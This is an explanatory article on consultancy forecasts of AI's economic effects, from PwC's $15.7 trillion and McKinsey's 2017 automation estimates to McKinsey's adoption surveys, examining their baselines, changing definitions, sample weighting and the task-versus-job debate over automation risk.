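# Consultancy forecasts of AI adoption and productivity, from McKinsey's 2017 estimates to measured use

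## What the forecasts claimed and who made them

Consultancy forecasts of AI adoption and productivity are estimates of how many companies will use artificial intelligence, how much work it could take over and how much it will add to economic output. Consulting and market-research firms began to issue large ones in 2016. The best known come from the accounting and consulting firm PwC and the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI). In 2017, PwC estimated the gain in output at up to $15.7 trillion in 2030, which it noted was more than China and India together produced at the time. In 2018, MGI estimated the gain at about $13 trillion by 2030.

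Technical progress partly explains the timing of the early estimates. Machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, had improved quickly, and in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. The estimates also responded to worries about slow economic growth. Purdy and Daugherty opened *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, written for the consultancy Accenture, with charts showing that growth in many large economies had slowed since the 1980s, productivity was weakening, and the working-age population was stagnant or shrinking across much of the rich world. They cited the economist Robert Gordon, who expected another quarter century of sluggish productivity growth, and presented AI as the reason to reject his forecast. Accenture announced their findings on 28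 September 2016 under the title *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate*.

MGI is the research arm of the management consultancy McKinsey & Company. McKinsey's partners fund it, and it takes no commissions from clients. It published two of the estimates in 2017. *A future that works*, by Manyika and colleagues, came out in January and estimated how much of the world's paid work machines could do. *Artificial intelligence: the next digital frontier?*, by Bughin and colleagues, came out in June and surveyed executives about their companies' use of AI. *Notes from the AI frontier* followed in September 2018 and tried to model the whole world economy. *The economic potential of generative AI*, by Chui and colleagues, was published in June 2023 and covered systems that produce text and images.

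PwC published two large estimates, *Sizing the prize* (2017) and *Value in motion* (2025). Accenture followed its first report with *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Increase Corporate Profitability in 16 Industries* (2017). IDC, which sells market data on the technology industry, is the newest forecaster in the group and published *Artificial Intelligence Will Contribute $19.9 Trillion to the Global Economy through 2030* (2024).

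| Author | Published | Target year | Headline figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdy and Daugherty (Accenture) | September 2016 | 2035 | Annual growth rates double; labour productivity rises by up to 40% | Output of 12 rich economies, against expected growth without AI |
| McKinsey Global Institute | January 2017 | 2055, give or take 20 years | Machines could do half of today's work activities | Working time, not whole jobs |
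| McKinsey Global Institute | June 2017 | None: a survey of current use | 20% of companies use AI at scale or in a core part of the business | Adoption, among companies whose executives already knew about AI |
| Accenture | June 2017 | 2035 | $14 trillion of extra output; profitability 38% higher | Output and profits of 16 industries in 12 economies |
| PwC | June 2017 | 2030 | Up to $15.7 trillion, or 14% | World output in 2030, against 2030 without AI |
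| McKinsey Global Institute | September 2018 | 2030 | About 70% of companies adopt AI; about $13 trillion, or 16% | Adoption of at least one type of AI; extra world output after transition costs, against today's output |
| McKinsey Global Institute | June 2023 | None for the total | $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year | Value of 63 business uses of generative AI |
| IDC | September 2024 | 2030 | $19.9 trillion | Spending on AI and its knock-on effects, summed over several years |
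| PwC | April 2025 | 2035 | Up to 15 percentage points | Extra world output in the most favourable of three scenarios |

The dollar figures in the table are a poor guide to which forecaster was most optimistic. IDC's is the largest because it is a cumulative total, which IDC raised to $22.3 trillion in April 2025. For 2030 alone, IDC expected $4.9 trillion (Axios, *AI will add $19.9 trillion to global economy by 2030, IDC predicts*), less than a third of what PwC had suggested for that year. Accenture's $14 trillion covers only twelve countries, and MGI's 2023 figure covers only generative AI.

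Accenture also rounded up in its headlines. Purdy and Daugherty forecast that annual growth would rise from 2.6% to 4.6% in the United States, a little short of double, and from 0.8% to 2.7% in Japan, more than triple. The headline figure of "up to 40%" for labour productivity exceeded all twelve of their country results, which ranged from 11% to 37%. Still, these were enormous claims. An economy takes about 27 years to double in size at 2.6% annual growth and about 15 years at 4.6%.

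### Work, companies and output

The table contains three quantities that are easy to confuse. Self-service tills in a supermarket show how much they can differ.

Self-checkout tills can do most of the scanning that a cashier does. *Automation potential* is the share of working time that existing technology could in principle take over in this way, whether or not doing so would be profitable. Adoption is how many supermarkets have actually bought the tills. Productivity is how much the supermarkets sell for each hour of staff time, and it may improve less than hoped even where the tills are everywhere, because somebody has to stand beside them and clear the errors.

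MGI's January 2017 report estimated that machines could do about half of the world's work activities. This does not imply that half of all jobs would disappear, since most jobs mix activities that machines can do with others that they cannot. The June 2017 survey counted companies. The estimates from Accenture, PwC and IDC are about output, though IDC also counts the revenue of firms that sell AI. MGI's 2018 paper combines company adoption and output. Its $13 trillion output estimate depends partly on 70% of companies adopting AI in its average simulation, so an error in the adoption figure would also affect the output figure.

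### The terms behind the numbers

*Adoption* means that a company uses or invests in at least one AI technology. A bakery chain that tries out a demand-forecasting program in one of its forty shops is an adopter, and so is a rival that runs its ordering, staffing and deliveries on AI. Some surveys would exclude the first chain because it is only running a pilot. To distinguish between these levels of use, the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) added a second term, *absorption*. A company has fully absorbed AI when it has built all five of MGI's categories into its work across the organisation: computer vision, natural language, virtual assistants, robotic process automation (software that carries out routine office steps) and advanced machine learning. In the average simulation, fewer than half of companies reached full absorption by 2030.

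*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. If two bakers work a total of ten hours and bake 200 loaves, their productivity is 20 loaves an hour. If a bigger oven lets them bake 300 loaves in the same time, their productivity rises to 30 loaves an hour.

The bakers did not become cleverer in that example; they got more equipment. Economists use *total factor productivity* (TFP) for the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. If the same bakers, with the same oven and the same hours, rearrange the kitchen and get 10% more bread out of it, the 10% is TFP. For a whole economy the usual calculation is a subtraction:

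TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in hours) − (capital's share of income × growth in capital)

Suppose that output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 3%, and that workers receive two thirds of national income. Labour then accounts for about 0.7 points of the growth and capital for 1 point, which leaves roughly 1.3 points for total factor productivity (TFP). Growth models usually include new technology in this remainder. Purdy and Daugherty instead treated AI as a separate factor of production, alongside labour and capital, which is a large part of why their numbers were so high.

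New technologies usually spread along an *S-curve*, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. For some years only enthusiasts had home internet connections, then most households got one within about a decade, and after that growth was slow because few households remained to connect. The McKinsey Global Institute expected AI to follow such a curve, with a contribution to growth three or more times as large by 2030 as over the first five years, and it warned against reading a slow start as proof that the effect would be small. This is reasonable as economics, but it makes the forecast hard to test early, since a slow start would be expected whether the gains were still to come or never arrived.

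The *baseline* is the output an estimate is compared with. A bakery that sells 100 loaves a day now might expect to sell 120 in 2030 because the neighbourhood is growing, or 130 if it also buys a new oven. The gain is 30 loaves compared with today's sales, but 10 compared with the sales expected without the oven. Only the second comparison isolates the oven's effect, but forecasters have used both kinds. This is why the table lists PwC's $15.7 trillion as 14% and MGI's smaller $13 trillion as 16%. PwC divided by the output it expected in 2030 without AI, which works out at roughly $112 trillion. MGI divided by output at the time of its forecast, roughly $81 trillion.

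A baseline without AI is also harder to construct than in the bakery example. PwC built its 2017 baseline from population growth, growth in the capital stock and technological change at its historical average rate. That average already includes the effects of earlier inventions such as the computer. If those effects are now fading and AI merely replaces them, the economy will grow at its normal pace and AI's contribution won't appear as growth above the baseline. PwC conceded that it is very difficult to tell whether AI will add to the historical rate or only maintain it.

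The problem recurred in another form in 2025, when PwC took its baseline from a standard set of long-run projections that already assumed some progress in AI. To avoid counting AI twice, PwC cut the growth in those projections by a fifth. It based this estimate on a 2011 publication by Manyika and Roxburgh and acknowledged that the true share is unknown. Because of the cut, some of the gain that PwC's model credits to AI must be growth that the original projections already included.

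### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, and events can prove it wrong. A scenario describes what would follow if certain assumptions held. When a couple work out what they could afford if one of them lost their job, their sums aren't wrong just because both keep their jobs.

Most of the estimates in the table describe AI's potential effect rather than predict what will happen. PwC titled the explanation of its 2017 model "Net effect of AI, not growth prediction", because trade disputes, financial crises and other shocks could cancel the effect of AI, and because the baseline was uncertain in the way just described. It asked readers to treat $15.7 trillion as the potential size of a prize. The McKinsey Global Institute called its 2018 work a simulation and a guide to potential impact. IDC, by contrast, wrote that it "predicts" its total.

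The headline sentences do not keep to this. Elsewhere in the same 2017 report, PwC wrote that global GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces) "will be up to 14% higher in 2030". "Will be" is the wording of a forecast, but "up to" makes 14% a ceiling, so an outcome of 2% would be consistent with it. The trade publication The Global Treasurer dropped "up to" when it covered the study in *PwC sees AI boosting global growth* (2017), writing that world output "will be 14% higher".

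PwC's later work is the clearest example of a scenario exercise. Its modellers described three versions of the world in 2035, quantified each and ran them through the same economic model. *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) reports that, with responsible use and international cooperation, AI would add up to 15 percentage points to world output over the decade, or about one point a year. The gain falls to 8% with less trust and cooperation, and to 1% in the pessimistic scenario. PwC describes all three scenarios as plausible. It adds that in the pessimistic one, AI eliminates more work than it creates, and the economy could end up smaller than under business as usual once climate damage is included. The title gives only the 15-point figure, so readers could mistake the top of the range for its middle.

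### How little the forecasters agreed on in 2017

Analysts in 2017 disagreed widely even about how much money companies would make by selling AI products, a much narrower measure than world output. In its June 2017 report, MGI noted that published forecasts of the size of the AI market in 2025 ranged from $644 million to $126 billion, with the highest nearly 200 times the lowest.

Different definitions of the market can explain part of such a gap. An analyst who counts only software sold as AI will find a far smaller market than one who also counts chips, servers and consultants' fees. But the lowest forecast was hard to reconcile with what companies were already spending. MGI estimated that they invested between $26 billion and $39 billion in AI in 2016, at least forty times that forecast for the whole market in 2025.

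## Counting adopters by asking executives: McKinsey's surveys since 2017

McKinsey has surveyed executives about their companies' use of AI almost every year since 2017. The first survey appeared in MGI's June 2017 report and covered 3,073 executives who already knew about AI, across ten countries and 14 sectors. MGI asked about eight technologies and found that 20% of companies used at least one of them at scale or in a core part of the business.

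That was a strict test of use, since a company with only a trial would fail it, but the list of technologies was looser. It included robotic process automation, such as a program that copies amounts from emailed invoices into the accounts. Much of this software follows fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Only 9% of companies used machine learning, the technology behind most of the excitement at the time, so more than half of MGI's adopters must have qualified through other technologies.

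MGI also reviewed 160 individual uses of AI and found that 12% had passed the experimental stage. This is compatible with the 20% because it counts projects instead of companies. A retailer with one working system and ten trials counts as an adopter, although most of its projects are still experiments.

### What "20 percent of firms" meant

The June 2017 report gives its main result as "20 percent of firms", but according to a footnote, MGI weighted the answers by company size. The figure therefore refers to firms that employ 20% of the workforce, rather than to 20% of all firms.

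In a hypothetical economy of ten companies, one has 300 workers and uses AI, while the other nine have 100 workers each and don't. One company in ten uses AI, so the firm-weighted adoption rate is 10%. But that company employs 300 of the 1,200 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 25%.

Now suppose the survey leaves out three of the smaller companies because their heads have never heard of AI. The remaining seven companies have 900 workers, 300 of them at the adopter, so the rate rises to 33% even though no company has installed anything new.

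Weighting by employment is reasonable in a study of economic effects, because a steelworks with 5,000 workers matters more to national output than a café with five. It misleads only readers who take "firms" literally. Leaving out executives who knew nothing about AI is harder to justify. They couldn't have given useful answers about eight varieties of it, but their companies were very probably not using AI at scale and belong in the total. If a fifth of the workforce had been in such companies, a true rate of 16% would have come out as 20%.

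### Which industries were ahead

High tech and telecommunications, the automotive industry and financial services topped MGI's sector ranking, while education, health care and travel were near the bottom. The order roughly follows how far each industry had already digitised its work. A bank, for example, has years of transaction records from which a program can learn, far more than a small hotel has. A November 2018 paper in MGI's *Notes from the AI frontier* series found the same link among individual companies. At the most digitised firms, 67% of respondents said that their company had built AI into its standard processes, against 43% elsewhere.

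MGI also asked companies how they expected their AI spending to change over the next three years. The sectors that were already ahead planned the largest increases, so their lead would have grown if companies had kept to their plans.

Executives' expectations about AI have not always been accurate, though. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that only 14% reported such a reduction a year later. Those questions were about jobs, so they are only indirect evidence about budgets.

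The ranking is also imprecise. With 3,073 answers spread over 14 sectors, the average sector had about 220. Even in a perfectly random sample of that size, a result of 20% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. An error of that size could change the order of two neighbouring sectors, but it would not erase the gap between telecoms and education. Later surveys had smaller sector samples. One breakdown in the 2018 survey had 46 respondents from retail, and a comparable one in the 2026 survey had 44 from insurance. With about 50 answers, the margin of error for a 20% result grows to eleven points.

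The industries leading in AI adoption changed little at first in McKinsey's surveys. Telecoms, high tech and financial services led in 2018. According to McKinsey's *Global survey* (2020), high tech and telecoms led again two years later, with the automotive industry just behind. Official statistics by industry are a better test of whether the ranking held.

### Ten more surveys and three changes of question

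McKinsey ran ten further surveys between 2018 and 2026. In later editions, it charted the results as a single line rising from 20% to 89% and stated in footnotes that the definition of adoption had changed during that time. A "function" in these definitions is a part of the business, such as marketing, manufacturing or human resources.

| Survey | What counted as adoption | Respondents | Result |
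|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Using AI at scale or in a core part of the business | 3,073 | 20% |
| 2018 | Having at least one AI capability embedded in processes or products | 2,135 | 47% |
| 2019 | Same as 2018 | – | 58% |
| 2020 | Having adopted AI in at least one function | 2,395 | 50% |
| 2021 | Same as 2020 | More than 1,800 | 56% |
| 2022 | Same as 2020 | 1,492 | 50% |
| 2023 | Same as 2020 | – | 55% |
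| 2024, first survey | Same as 2020 | – | 72% |
| 2024, second survey | Same as 2020 | 1,491 | 78% |
| 2025 | Regularly using AI in at least one function | 1,993 | 88% |
| 2026 | Same as 2025 | 1,719 | 89% |

McKinsey's definition of adoption first changed between 2017 and 2018, when the reported rate rose from 20% to 47%. A company no longer had to use AI at scale or in a core part of its business to count as an adopter; one embedded AI capability was enough. Only 21% of respondents to the 2018 survey said their company had embedded AI in several parts of the business. This is closer to the 2017 definition, though not the same, and the result is almost identical to the 2017 rate.

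At the same time, McKinsey replaced its weighting by company size with a weighting by country and drew respondents from a wider range of jobs. The 2018 list of nine capabilities also included physical robots and autonomous vehicles. Half of the respondents in the automotive industry said that their company had embedded physical robotics, against 16% of all respondents. Car factories used robots long before the recent advances in machine learning, and the survey left respondents to judge which robots counted as AI. McKinsey acknowledged that some people would not class robotic process automation software as AI, but included it because the systems increasingly contained AI.

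With so many changes, nobody can say how much of the 27-point rise was real. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022) nevertheless opened its review of the first five years by stating that adoption had "more than doubled" since 2017, and gave the different definitions in a footnote.

The second break falls between 2019 and 2020, when the rate dropped from 58% to 50%. McKinsey noted at the time that it had asked about adoption differently the year before, so the drop doesn't show that companies had stopped using AI. By 2022, though, McKinsey described 2019 as the year adoption had "peaked".

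The definition stayed the same from 2020 to 2024, so these years are the most useful part of the series. The adoption rate rose from 50% in 2020 to 56% in 2021, then fell back to 50% in 2022. Companies seldom install a technology one year and remove it the next, so the fall probably had more to do with who answered the survey than with companies dropping AI. A random sample of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and weighting widens it. Results for some regions were especially unstable. *The state of AI in 2021* put adoption in emerging economies at 57%, up from 45% a year earlier. McKinsey concluded in 2022 that adoption had reached a plateau, and the results from 2020 to 2022 fit that.

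The rate then jumped from 55% in 2023 to 72% in the first survey of 2024, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in early 2024* (2024). Generative AI is the likely cause. A chart in McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* shows the share of organisations using it rising from 33% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Neither the wording nor ordinary sampling error can account for a 17-point increase in the overall rate.

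The rise was probably real, but adoption had also become easier. A company that wanted to forecast demand with machine learning in 2019 needed suitable data and usually a specialist. In 2024 it could buy its marketing department a chatbot subscription in an afternoon, and McKinsey would count either as adoption in one function. Chatbots are still the most widely used kind of AI. In 2026, 47% of respondents said their organisation was scaling them across the business, while only about two in ten said so of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

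The third break came in 2025, when the survey's wording changed from "adopted" to "regularly using". The change could have raised the result, because a company whose employees use a chatbot every day without any decision from management fits the new wording better than the old. It could also have lowered the result, because a company that has installed a fraud detector but hardly ever runs it fits only the old wording. The rise from 78% to 88% therefore combines growth with a wording effect of unknown size and direction.

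McKinsey also asked in its later surveys how far companies had got, so a rough comparison with 2017 is still possible. In 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 44% of the organisations using AI were scaling it across the enterprise, while the others were still experimenting or running pilots. Since 89% used AI at all, about 39% of all respondents were at organisations scaling it. "Scaling" is not quite the same as "at scale or in a core part of the business", and the two samples differ, but the comparison suggests that serious use roughly doubled in nine years. The joined-up line shows it more than quadrupling.

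### How many companies see an effect on profit

Since 2020, McKinsey has also asked how much AI adds to a company's operating profit, measured as earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT). In 2026, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI. The news site Silicon Canals reported 39% for 2025, and McKinsey describes the share as essentially unchanged. Over the same year, the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling the technology rose from 38% to 44%, so wider use had not yet led more respondents to attribute profit to AI.

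McKinsey doesn't make clear whether the 37% is a share of all respondents or only of those whose organisations use AI. If it is the second, the figure would be about a third of the whole sample.

The earlier surveys' results are surprisingly rosy by comparison. In 2020, 22% of respondents credited AI with more than 5% of operating profit. techUK's *Global Survey*, the British technology trade association's summary of the 2021 results, put the share reporting at least 5% at 27%, and in 2022 it was about a quarter. By 2026, only 6% of respondents both credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its value "significant". The second condition makes the group smaller, but most respondents who credited AI with that much profit would presumably call its value significant.

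Newcomers with little experience of AI can explain at most part of the fall. If the 2022 figure covered only companies using AI, which were half of the sample, then about 12% of all respondents credited AI with at least 5% of profit that year. In 2026, 6% met the test, even though far more companies were using AI. Either many early adopters lost their gains, or earlier respondents credited AI more generously. The second seems more likely, because company accounts don't list profit from AI and each answer depends on the respondent's judgement of what would have happened without it.

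Respondents are far more positive about AI's effect on their own work. In 2026, 80% of those who used AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive. Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that companies need to redesign their work around AI to turn these individual gains into profit. This is plausible, since an analyst who finishes a report an hour early adds nothing to profit unless the company has a use for the hour. The gap could also mean that people overestimate how much time they save, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

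### Who answers, and McKinsey's defence of its sample

The accuracy of all these percentages depends on whether the people who answer resemble the people who don't. A manager who has just introduced AI has more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it than one who has no plans to use it. If many managers behave this way, the surveys will overstate adoption.

MGI defended its 2017 sample by saying it had planned for this problem and checked for it. Writing for the economics site VoxEU, members of the research team described a stratified survey of top executives at about 3,000 companies. Stratifying means dividing the population into groups, such as industries or countries, and collecting answers from each so that no group dominates by accident. MGI also tested for response bias, a systematic difference between those who reply and those who do not. It still admitted that the sample might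 lean towards early movers. Stratification does little to prevent this, because a survey can include the right number of Italian retailers even if most of those that reply are keen on AI.

Since 2018 McKinsey has weighted survey answers by each country's share of world output, to adjust for differences in response rates between countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if Americans gave only a tenth of the answers, each of their answers would count two and a half times. The weighting does not correct for which executives respond within each country.

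It also means that the later results are shares of respondents, not firm-weighted or employment-weighted rates. Those respondents work disproportionately for large organisations. In 2026, 36% of them were at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, a size that very few companies reach. Of these large organisations, 54% were scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of the smaller ones.

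Most of the 2026 respondents also used AI in their own jobs. McKinsey put one question only to those who did, and the groups it lists for that question add up to 1,490 of the 1,719 participants. About 650 of them were top executives. The respondents may be typical of the people McKinsey reaches, but they are not representative of workers in general.

McKinsey has better evidence for comparisons over time. Tinkoff and colleagues checked the results on jobs by looking separately at the 552 people who had answered in both 2025 and 2026, and found the same pattern as in the full sample. This makes it less likely that a change of respondents produced those results. The check can't show whether the sample represents companies in general, because these people chose to answer McKinsey's survey twice.

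Some economists who run their own business surveys are sceptical of McKinsey's. For *Firm Data on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. They class McKinsey's as a paid internet survey, and object that it is unclear whether respondents to such surveys are really executives and know enough to answer. They contrast McKinsey's 88% adoption rate for 2025 with a rate of about 9% in a US Census Bureau survey from 2024, although they also doubt that everyone who answered the Census Bureau survey was well informed.

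McKinsey's 2026 report gives the number of people who took part but not the number it invited, so outsiders can't work out how many declined. A survey of American finance chiefs reports its sample more openly. Its *AI Survey Appendix* shows that 602 of the panel's roughly 2,500 members answered the questions on AI at the end of 2025, a response rate of 24%, or 45% counting only members who had taken part in the previous two years. The researchers also compared respondents' past forecasts with what later happened at their companies.

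## From work tasks to dates: the January 2017 automation estimate

McKinsey's surveys depend on what executives know about their own companies, whereas *A future that works* starts from descriptions of what people do at work. Manyika and colleagues at MGI judged which of those activities a machine could perform, then estimated how long employers would take to automate them. They concluded that existing technology could in principle do 49% of the world's paid work, measured by time, and that machines could be doing half of today's work by about 2055.

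### From 800 occupations to a share of working time

MGI started with US data from O*NET, a government database that lists the activities in each occupation, and from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which records how many people do each job and what they earn. MGI split about 800 occupations into just over 2,000 activities, many of which recur in different jobs. Nurses and hotel receptionists, for example, both type people's details into a record.

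MGI then listed 18 human capabilities in five groups: sensory perception, thinking (such as planning or recognising patterns), natural language, social and emotional skills, and physical skills such as dexterity. For each activity, it judged which capabilities a worker needs and at what level: below that of the median person, at the median, or in the top quarter. It rated technology on the same scale. An activity counted as automatable if technology reached the necessary level in every capability the activity required. The technology had to have been demonstrated, but it didn't have to be on sale as a finished product.

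One of MGI's own illustrations was the retail salesperson. The hours and ratings below are invented, but the steps are MGI's.

| Activity | Hours a week | Most demanding capability | Level needed | Technology's level | Automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing sales | 10 | Retrieving information | Median | Top quarter | Yes |
| Checking stock | 8 | Recognising known patterns | Median | Top quarter | Yes |
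| Answering questions about products | 12 | Understanding language | Median | Below median | No |
| Demonstrating products | 6 | Social and emotional skills | Median | Below median | No |
| Greeting customers | 4 | Social and emotional skills | Median | Below median | No |

Machines could do 18 of the 40 hours, so the automation potential is 45%. If technology for understanding language improves by one grade, 12 more hours become automatable at once and the potential rises to 75%. A machine that answers most customers' questions but not the awkward ones therefore adds either none of those 12 hours or all of them, depending on whether the technology has reached the higher grade.

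MGI went from occupations to the whole economy by adding up the hours of all workers. Its US figures for seven broad types of activity illustrate the calculation.

| Type of activity | Share of US working time | Share automatable | Contribution to total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable physical work | 18% | 81% | 14.6 |
| Processing data | 16% | 69% | 11.0 |
| Collecting data | 17% | 64% | 10.9 |
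| Unpredictable physical work | 12% | 26% | 3.1 |
| Dealing with customers and other outsiders | 16% | 20% | 3.2 |
| Applying expertise | 14% | 18% | 2.5 |
| Managing people | 7% | 9% | 0.6 |
| All work | 100% | | 46 |

Four fifths of the American total comes from data work and from physical work in predictable settings, such as packing boxes on a production line. MGI extended the analysis to 46 countries with about 80% of the world's workforce and arrived at 49%. This step is weaker because the detailed activity lists describe American jobs. A farm worker in Iowa does different tasks from one in Bihar, even if statisticians give both the same job title.

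MGI estimated that machines could do at least 30% of the work in about 60% of occupations, but that fewer than 5% consisted entirely of automatable activities.

### Jobs or tasks: the dispute over method

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. MGI's 49% is close to this even better-known figure by coincidence and does not confirm it, since MGI's figure is a share of hours rather than jobs.

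Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on how the labels related to nine characteristics of the work, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. They counted every job in an occupation with a probability above 70% as high risk.

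Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne had given retail salespeople a 92% probability of automation, yet only 4% of these workers did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues therefore used an international survey in which workers described their own tasks. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then calculated a new probability for each worker. By this method, only 9% of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 rich countries.

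Part of this gap comes from the 70% threshold. In an occupation with 100 workers and an average automation probability of 75%, Frey and Osborne would count all 100 as high risk. If half of the workers have more varied duties and score 65%, while the rest score 85%, a method that scores individuals would count only 50, although the average is still 75%.

Frey and Osborne have since replied that they too used information about tasks, and that the rival model also relied on workers' personal characteristics, such as sex and education. This complaint is fair, because a driver's education doesn't affect how hard it is to automate a delivery van. But it doesn't justify treating all salespeople as identical. The 9% estimate also isn't an independent check on Frey and Osborne's judgement of what machines can do, since Arntz and her colleagues started from their probabilities.

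MGI's method falls between the two. It broke jobs into activities, which answers the main objection to Frey and Osborne, but it gave everyone in an occupation the same list, so it missed the differences between workers that mattered to Arntz. It also avoided the threshold problem by counting hours. In the example above, MGI would count 18 of the salesperson's 40 hours, Frey and Osborne would count the whole job, and Arntz and her colleagues would probably not count it at all. MGI's approach is the most informative of the three about how work might change, though it still depends on experts' ratings of technology.

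### How potential became a timeline

MGI thought technology could already do nearly half of all work in 2017, but that automating this work might take until 2055. The gap arose because its model included four delays before an activity is automated.

Technology must first reach the necessary level in every capability, and MGI used interviews with experts and past progress to estimate when it would. Developers must then turn the capability into a product for a particular job, and that product must come to cost less than the wages of the people it would replace. Finally, the product must spread from company to company. To estimate how long this would take, MGI used the adoption curves of earlier technologies, which had taken 5 to 16 years to reach half of their eventual users and 8 to 28 years to reach 90%.

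Suppose technology first matches the median salesperson at answering shoppers' questions in 2027, and developers then need three years to build a product. In 2030 the product costs $30,000 a year for each worker it replaces, and the price falls by 10% a year. Where salespeople earn $20,000 a year, the product becomes cheaper than a worker in 2034, and adoption reaches half of shops sometime between 2039 and 2050. Where they earn $6,000, it becomes cheaper in 2046 and reaches half of shops sometime between 2051 and 2062. The lower wage delays automation by 12 years in this example.

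MGI combined the fast assumptions into an early scenario and the slow ones into a late scenario. Its central date for automating half of today's working time was 2055, but it allowed for this happening up to 20 years earlier or later, between 2035 and 2075. Today's working time excludes new kinds of work that people take up in the meantime, so reaching 50% would not mean that half of the workforce was idle.

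MGI did not say how likely the true date was to fall within the range, so the range is not a statistical margin of error. A footnote on a McKinsey slide, which the US National Academies have put online, defines the midpoint in the 2023 version of the model as the average of the early and late scenarios. The central date is therefore not a separate estimate of the most likely outcome, and a more cautious late scenario would make it later even if views of the most likely outcome had not changed.

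### The productivity estimate and the workers it depends on

MGI estimated from these scenarios that automation could add between 0.8% and 1.4% a year to global productivity growth from 2015 to 2065. Even the low end is higher than MGI's estimates for the steam engine, which were 0.3% a year between 1850 and 1910, and for information technology, which were 0.6% a year between 1995 and 2005.

MGI assumed that workers displaced by machines would find new work and be as productive in it as they had been in 2014. A simple calculation makes clear how much depends on this. Let *a* be the share of today's work that machines take over, *e* the share of displaced workers who find new jobs, and *p* their productivity in those jobs compared with before. If output starts at 1, then after 50 years:

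output = (1 − a) + a + (a × e × p) = 1 + (a × e × p)

The three terms in the middle are the work that people keep, the work that machines take over, and the new work that displaced workers do. If machines take over half of today's work and all the displaced workers do equally productive new work, output rises by half, or 0.8% a year. If machines take over nearly all of today's work, output doubles, or grows 1.4% a year. These results match both ends of MGI's range, but its model must differ in detail, because its late scenario doesn't have half of today's work automated until about 2075.

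The machines only make what people made before, so all of the growth in this formula comes from what the displaced workers go on to produce. The next table holds the share of automated work at one half and varies what happens to those workers.

| What happens to displaced workers | Output after 50 years (start = 100) | Output growth a year | Growth in output per hour worked a year |
|---|---|---|---|
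| All find equally productive work | 150 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| All find work, but are half as productive | 125 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Half find equally productive work, half find none | 125 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| None find work | 100 | 0% | 1.4% |

Oddly, the last column shows labour productivity growing fastest when no displaced worker finds a job, because the same output is then divided by half as many hours. MGI's figure is therefore best read as extra output from a fully employed workforce. Anyone who later finds strong productivity growth in official statistics would also need to check employment before crediting MGI with a good forecast. The calculation is generous in ignoring the cost of the machines, but strict in ignoring any improvement in quality or speed from using them.

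Research on layoffs gives reason to doubt the assumption, at least for the people directly affected. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers ran into trouble earned about 25% less a year, on average, over the long term. If pay is a fair guide to productivity and every displaced worker suffered such a loss permanently, the 0.8% would shrink to about 0.6%. The assumption is more plausible over 50 years than over five, because most of the people displaced in the 2020s will have retired by 2065 and their successors can train for different jobs from the start.

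MGI examined the question in *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, published later in 2017. According to the summary reposted by the German website Sonnenseite, the report concluded that there may be enough work for full employment until 2030 under most scenarios. This is not enough to support the productivity estimate, because it covers only 15 of the 50 years, and many people could move to less productive jobs even with full employment, as in the second row of the table.

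### What changed after generative AI

Six years later, MGI brought its dates forward. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, forecast that machines would take over half of today's work activities between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint in 2045. MGI also raised its estimate of how much work technology could already automate. Business Insider reported the new figure as 60% to 70% of employees' time, for generative AI and other technologies combined.

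McKinsey gave the technology's better understanding of natural language as the main reason, since activities that need this ability take up 25% of all working time. This is the same jump as in the salesperson example, but across the whole economy. In 2017 MGI expected technology to match the median person's understanding of language in 2027 at the earliest, but in 2023 it judged that technology had already done so.

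The new scores for individual types of work only partly fit this explanation. A chart in McKinsey's *Automatic for the people* shows the 2023 automation potential with and without generative AI. Generative AI raises it from 24% to 45% for dealing with customers and other outsiders, and from 73% to 90.5% for processing data. The potential for predictable physical work hardly changes, as one would expect, and is 73%.

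But MGI had given predictable physical work a higher score, 81%, in 2017, and machines had surely not become worse at tasks such as packing boxes since then. The score for unpredictable physical work, such as repairs in people's homes, rose from 26% to 45% even without generative AI. The 2017 scores are for the United States and the later ones may cover more countries, which could account for some of the difference, but a near doubling is hard to explain that way. Either robots had improved a great deal in six years or MGI had changed how it rated them. Either way, the original scores for physical work were a shaky basis for a forecast reaching to 2055.

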